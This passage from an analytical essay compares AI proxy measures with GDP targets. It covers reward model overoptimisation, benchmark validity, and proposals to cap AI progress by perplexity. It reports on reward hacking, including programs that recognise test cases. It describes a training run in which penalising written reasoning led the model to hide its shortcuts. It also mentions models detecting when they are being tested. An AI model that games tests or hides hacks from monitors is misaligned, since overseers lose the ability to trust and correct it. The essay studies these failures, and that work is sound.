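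The proof assumes that the true rewards of different answers are unrelated, which is unrealistic, since a person who dislikes one rude answer will probably dislike others. But the predicted pattern also appeared in an experiment with real prompts. A gold model with 70 billion parameters, almost 12 times the size of the one used in 2022, labelled up to 300,000 pairs. Reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from these labels. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, and it still fit when the researchers added noise to the labels.

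This is discouraging for developers, because ratings are expensive and each tenfold increase helps less than the last. The judge is still a model, so the experiment also cannot detect what human raters miss.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this reasoning for signs of *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut without doing the real task. For example, a model asked to write a program might write one that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results. The written reasoning is a proxy for how the model reached its answer, and it is useful as long as training does not reward the model for what the reasoning contains.

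*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

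According to further details from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of reward hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26% during the run. A developer who judged the training by the reasoning alone would have thought that hacking had more than halved. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, hacks were mentioned about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. Both runs were small, and the effect could differ in size or speed in a large model. At the end of the first run, the reasoning still mentioned almost two-thirds of the hacks, so it had become a worse guide to hacking but not a useless one.

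### Benchmarks as operationalizations of ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it operationalizes an ability as a school test operationalizes knowledge of maths. In *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, Vinitsky (2026) argues that nobody cares about the usual benchmarks for their own sake. Researchers report that an algorithm plays old Atari games well, or solves a set of school maths problems, because they hope the improvement will carry over to some other problem, which they usually do not name.

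Cronbach and Meehl would have asked for evidence for that inference. Without it, a higher score supports only the claim that the system does better on those tasks. Vinitsky thinks this is why researchers still rely on variants of a training algorithm from about 2016. They have published many rivals that score better on some tasks, but they have no agreed way to turn scores into a ranking of algorithms. If one algorithm does best at games and another at controlling simulated robots, someone has to decide how much each result counts, as with any composite index.

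A benchmark can mislead even if nobody trains for it. When developers do, they can raise the score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. Gao and colleagues point out that *overfitting*, where a system does well on the examples it learned from and badly on new ones, is a special case of Goodhart's law. The usual defence is to test on examples the system has never seen, much as researchers used audit tests to check gains in schools.

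Testing a model on unseen questions does not reveal an ability that no benchmark measures. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the benchmark for it did not exist yet. Good behaviour in a test may also not carry over to ordinary use if the system can tell when it is being tested. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects this awareness to increase.

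### Perplexity as a limit on AI

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity as a proxy for use in AI policy. *Perplexity* measures how badly a language model predicts the *tokens* (words or parts of words) in text it has not seen. If the model gives each actual next token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2. Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*, which is 0.69 in this example. The loss is an average over tokens.

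Pachocki thinks that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that other techniques mainly put that intelligence to use. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in mathematics and cybersecurity. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI measures loss on its internal source code, where GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99. Pachocki expects models with a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 to have transformative new abilities, though he does not know which ones.

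He therefore wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a method to replace reading a model's written reasoning. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for a series of such limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

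Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, replied with his company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One is that loss is measured after *pretraining*, the stage in which the model learns to predict text, so it misses whatever reinforcement learning adds afterwards. The table lists examples from the reply, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), with each model's score on a capability index.

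| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss of the four, yet o3 scores 12 points higher on the index. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. These are selected cases, and the index is a proxy too. But they suggest that loss distinguishes strong models from weak ones much better than it ranks models of similar ability, just as GDP per head distinguishes rich countries from poor ones much better than it ranks countries of similar wealth. A limit has to distinguish between models of similar ability, because those are the ones a developer would be deciding whether to train.

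Kaplan's next objection is that developers can shift a model's measured loss by changing the training data or the format of the test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that one could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, but it would predict ordinary text badly. If one token in a thousand contained a Z, and the model gave each one a probability of e^−100, its loss would rise by 100/1,000, or 0.1. That is more than the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. An auditor would notice a missing letter, but might not notice if a developer had left the kind of code used in the test out of the training data.

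A limit on how low the loss may go would reverse the usual direction of gaming. Pretraining works by lowering the loss, and after years of developers pushing it down, the loss on unseen text is still informative. Under a limit, developers would have a reason to keep the loss high while making the model more capable. The loss's good record so far is weak evidence that it would stay informative under that pressure, for much the same reason that the Bank of England could not rely on its old money equation after the reform of 1971.

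The third drawback is that limiting pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning is also the stage at which reward models and penalties cause harm. According to Lorica, Anthropic also points out that developers could use the wait to find better ways to train models.

Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models both give the right next word a probability of one quarter. If the first treats the word as one token, its loss is log 4, or 1.39. If the second splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of one half, its loss per token is 0.69, although it predicts no better. Dividing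 the total loss by the number of characters would solve this, but each company also tests on its own private code, so for now outsiders can compare only the slopes of the curves.

Pachocki himself acknowledges that comparison is difficult and that the proposal neglects progress outside pretraining. He adds that loss is only distantly related to tests that anyone could act on, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a limit on perplexity would be good, though not as good as other ways to slow development, and could be one part of a larger scheme. Kaplan would rather track several things, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The weakness of this approach is that companies may agree on all the indicators and still disagree about whether the limit has been reached.

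### How far the comparison with GDP holds

Perplexity and GDP have similar histories. Kuznets's successors wanted to know how much the economy could produce, and AI researchers wanted to forecast how strong a model would be after pretraining. Each group got a number that worked well for its purpose, and others then proposed using that number to guide decisions.

The comparison is weaker for training because the optimiser is so different. A mayor who has to meet a growth target also has a conscience, a family in the city and perhaps a fear of prison, any of which may stop her from raising GDP in the most harmful ways. A training algorithm optimises only the reward it is given. If that reward omits honesty, only what the model learned earlier and the penalty for moving away from it can keep the model honest. However, the algorithm has no ambition or intent to deceive, and developers can change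 its objective overnight, whereas China's leaders would have to change what thousands of officials expect from their careers.

Training also moves faster than economic policy. China's GDP figures stayed informative for years under growth targets, whereas a chatbot's true reward can peak and start to fall within a single training run, before anyone has looked at its answers. But the speed makes experiments easier to run. Gao and colleagues could train the same chatbot against many reward models and plot where each one failed, and a developer who has trained too far can return to an earlier saved version. China can't rerun the 2010s with lower growth targets, and its cities still have the debt.

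The largest difference may be how well people can check the construct. Some AI tasks allow a better check than night lights provide for GDP. For example, a program can verify a mathematical proof line by line. Google could detect hidden hacks because the solutions still showed signs of them after the reasoning no longer mentioned them. For medical advice, the raters who supplied the training data are often the only judges available, and asking them again would repeat their mistakes. An independent check would require finding out months later whether the patients got better.
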